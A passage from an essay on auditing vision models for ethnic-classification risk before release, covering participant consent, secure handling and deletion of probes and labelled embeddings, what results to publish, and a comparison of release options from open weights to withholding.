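People who agree to a fairness study have not necessarily agreed to a test of how easily a model can identify their ethnicity. The consent form should describe that test and let them withdraw. Individual consent may not be enough for persecuted groups. Uyghur volunteers abroad can accept the risk for themselves, but a probe trained on their photographs could also work on Uyghurs who were never asked. Developers should probably at least consult organisations that represent the group. If those organisations object, developers could reasonably test a less sensitive distinction of similar difficulty instead, though the result would be less direct evidence of the risk.

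Henderson and colleagues also mention the well-being of people who annotate harmful data. Sorting strangers' faces by ethnicity for hours is unpleasant, and annotators should know the purpose and be free to stop.

### Handling what the audit creates

By the end of the audit, the developer will have built the kind of ethnic classifier the audit was meant to guard against. They will also have labelled photographs, saved embeddings with their labels, hundreds of trained probes and some fine-tuned encoders. The probes need as much care as the photographs, because a seven-way linear probe, at about 22 kilobytes, is small enough to email. The saved embeddings with labels are almost as sensitive, because training a new probe on them takes seconds.

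The simplest precaution is to score each classifier and then delete it, keeping only the results and the code. If others need to check the work, the developer can give selected researchers access, as Girrbach's team does with its labels and classifier. EU data protection law treats information that reveals a person's ethnic origin as special category data, and using it generally requires explicit consent or another specific justification. The label files therefore need their own legal basis and a deletion date.

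Deciding what to publish is harder. Scores for each rung and budget let outsiders judge the decision, but the exact wording of the best prompt, or the layer where groups separate most clearly, would mainly help someone trying to misuse the model. Erasers are also sensitive, because a linear eraser records the directions in which the groups differ. George and colleagues have good reasons for planning to release their projections, which remove identity and not ethnicity, but a developer with an ethnicity eraser should consider the risk of misuse before doing the same.

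### Choosing a response

The results can lead to four broad responses.

| Response | What it prevents | What it leaves open | When it fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish the weights | Nothing | Every rung, for anyone | Little or no uplift over public encoders |
| Publish with limits (licence, approved users) | Use by people who respect the terms or fail the checks | Leaks, and users beyond the reach of a court | Some uplift, mainly for commercial users |
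| Offer an interface only | Fine-tuning, and probing if customers never receive embeddings | Prompting, and probing if they do | Clear uplift, and a developer able to monitor use |
| Withhold | All outside use | Use by the developer, theft, and other people's models | Large uplift that nothing else available provides |

Limits on published weights are easy to evade. Meta required users to apply for access to the original LLaMA and forbade its use for surveillance, but the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, as Henderson and colleagues recount. A licence can still deter a company that fears being sued, and it gives a developer grounds to act against a product that openly advertises ethnic classification. A developer could easily add an explicit clause against sorting people by race or ethnicity, which would close the gap in licences that ban only biometric "identification".

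An interface gives more control if it returns product categories or search results rather than embeddings. If customers need the embeddings, the developer can first erase ethnicity from them and audit the erased version. Any ethnicity information that a nonlinear probe could still recover would then be the remaining risk.

Withholding a model makes sense only if the audit finds large uplift. Large uplift seems unlikely for another general encoder trained on web images, since CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are already public. It is more plausible for an encoder trained mainly on images of people, such as Sapiens2, or for one that needs far fewer labels to separate groups that existing classifiers confuse. Developers of such models have the most reason to run the audit before release.
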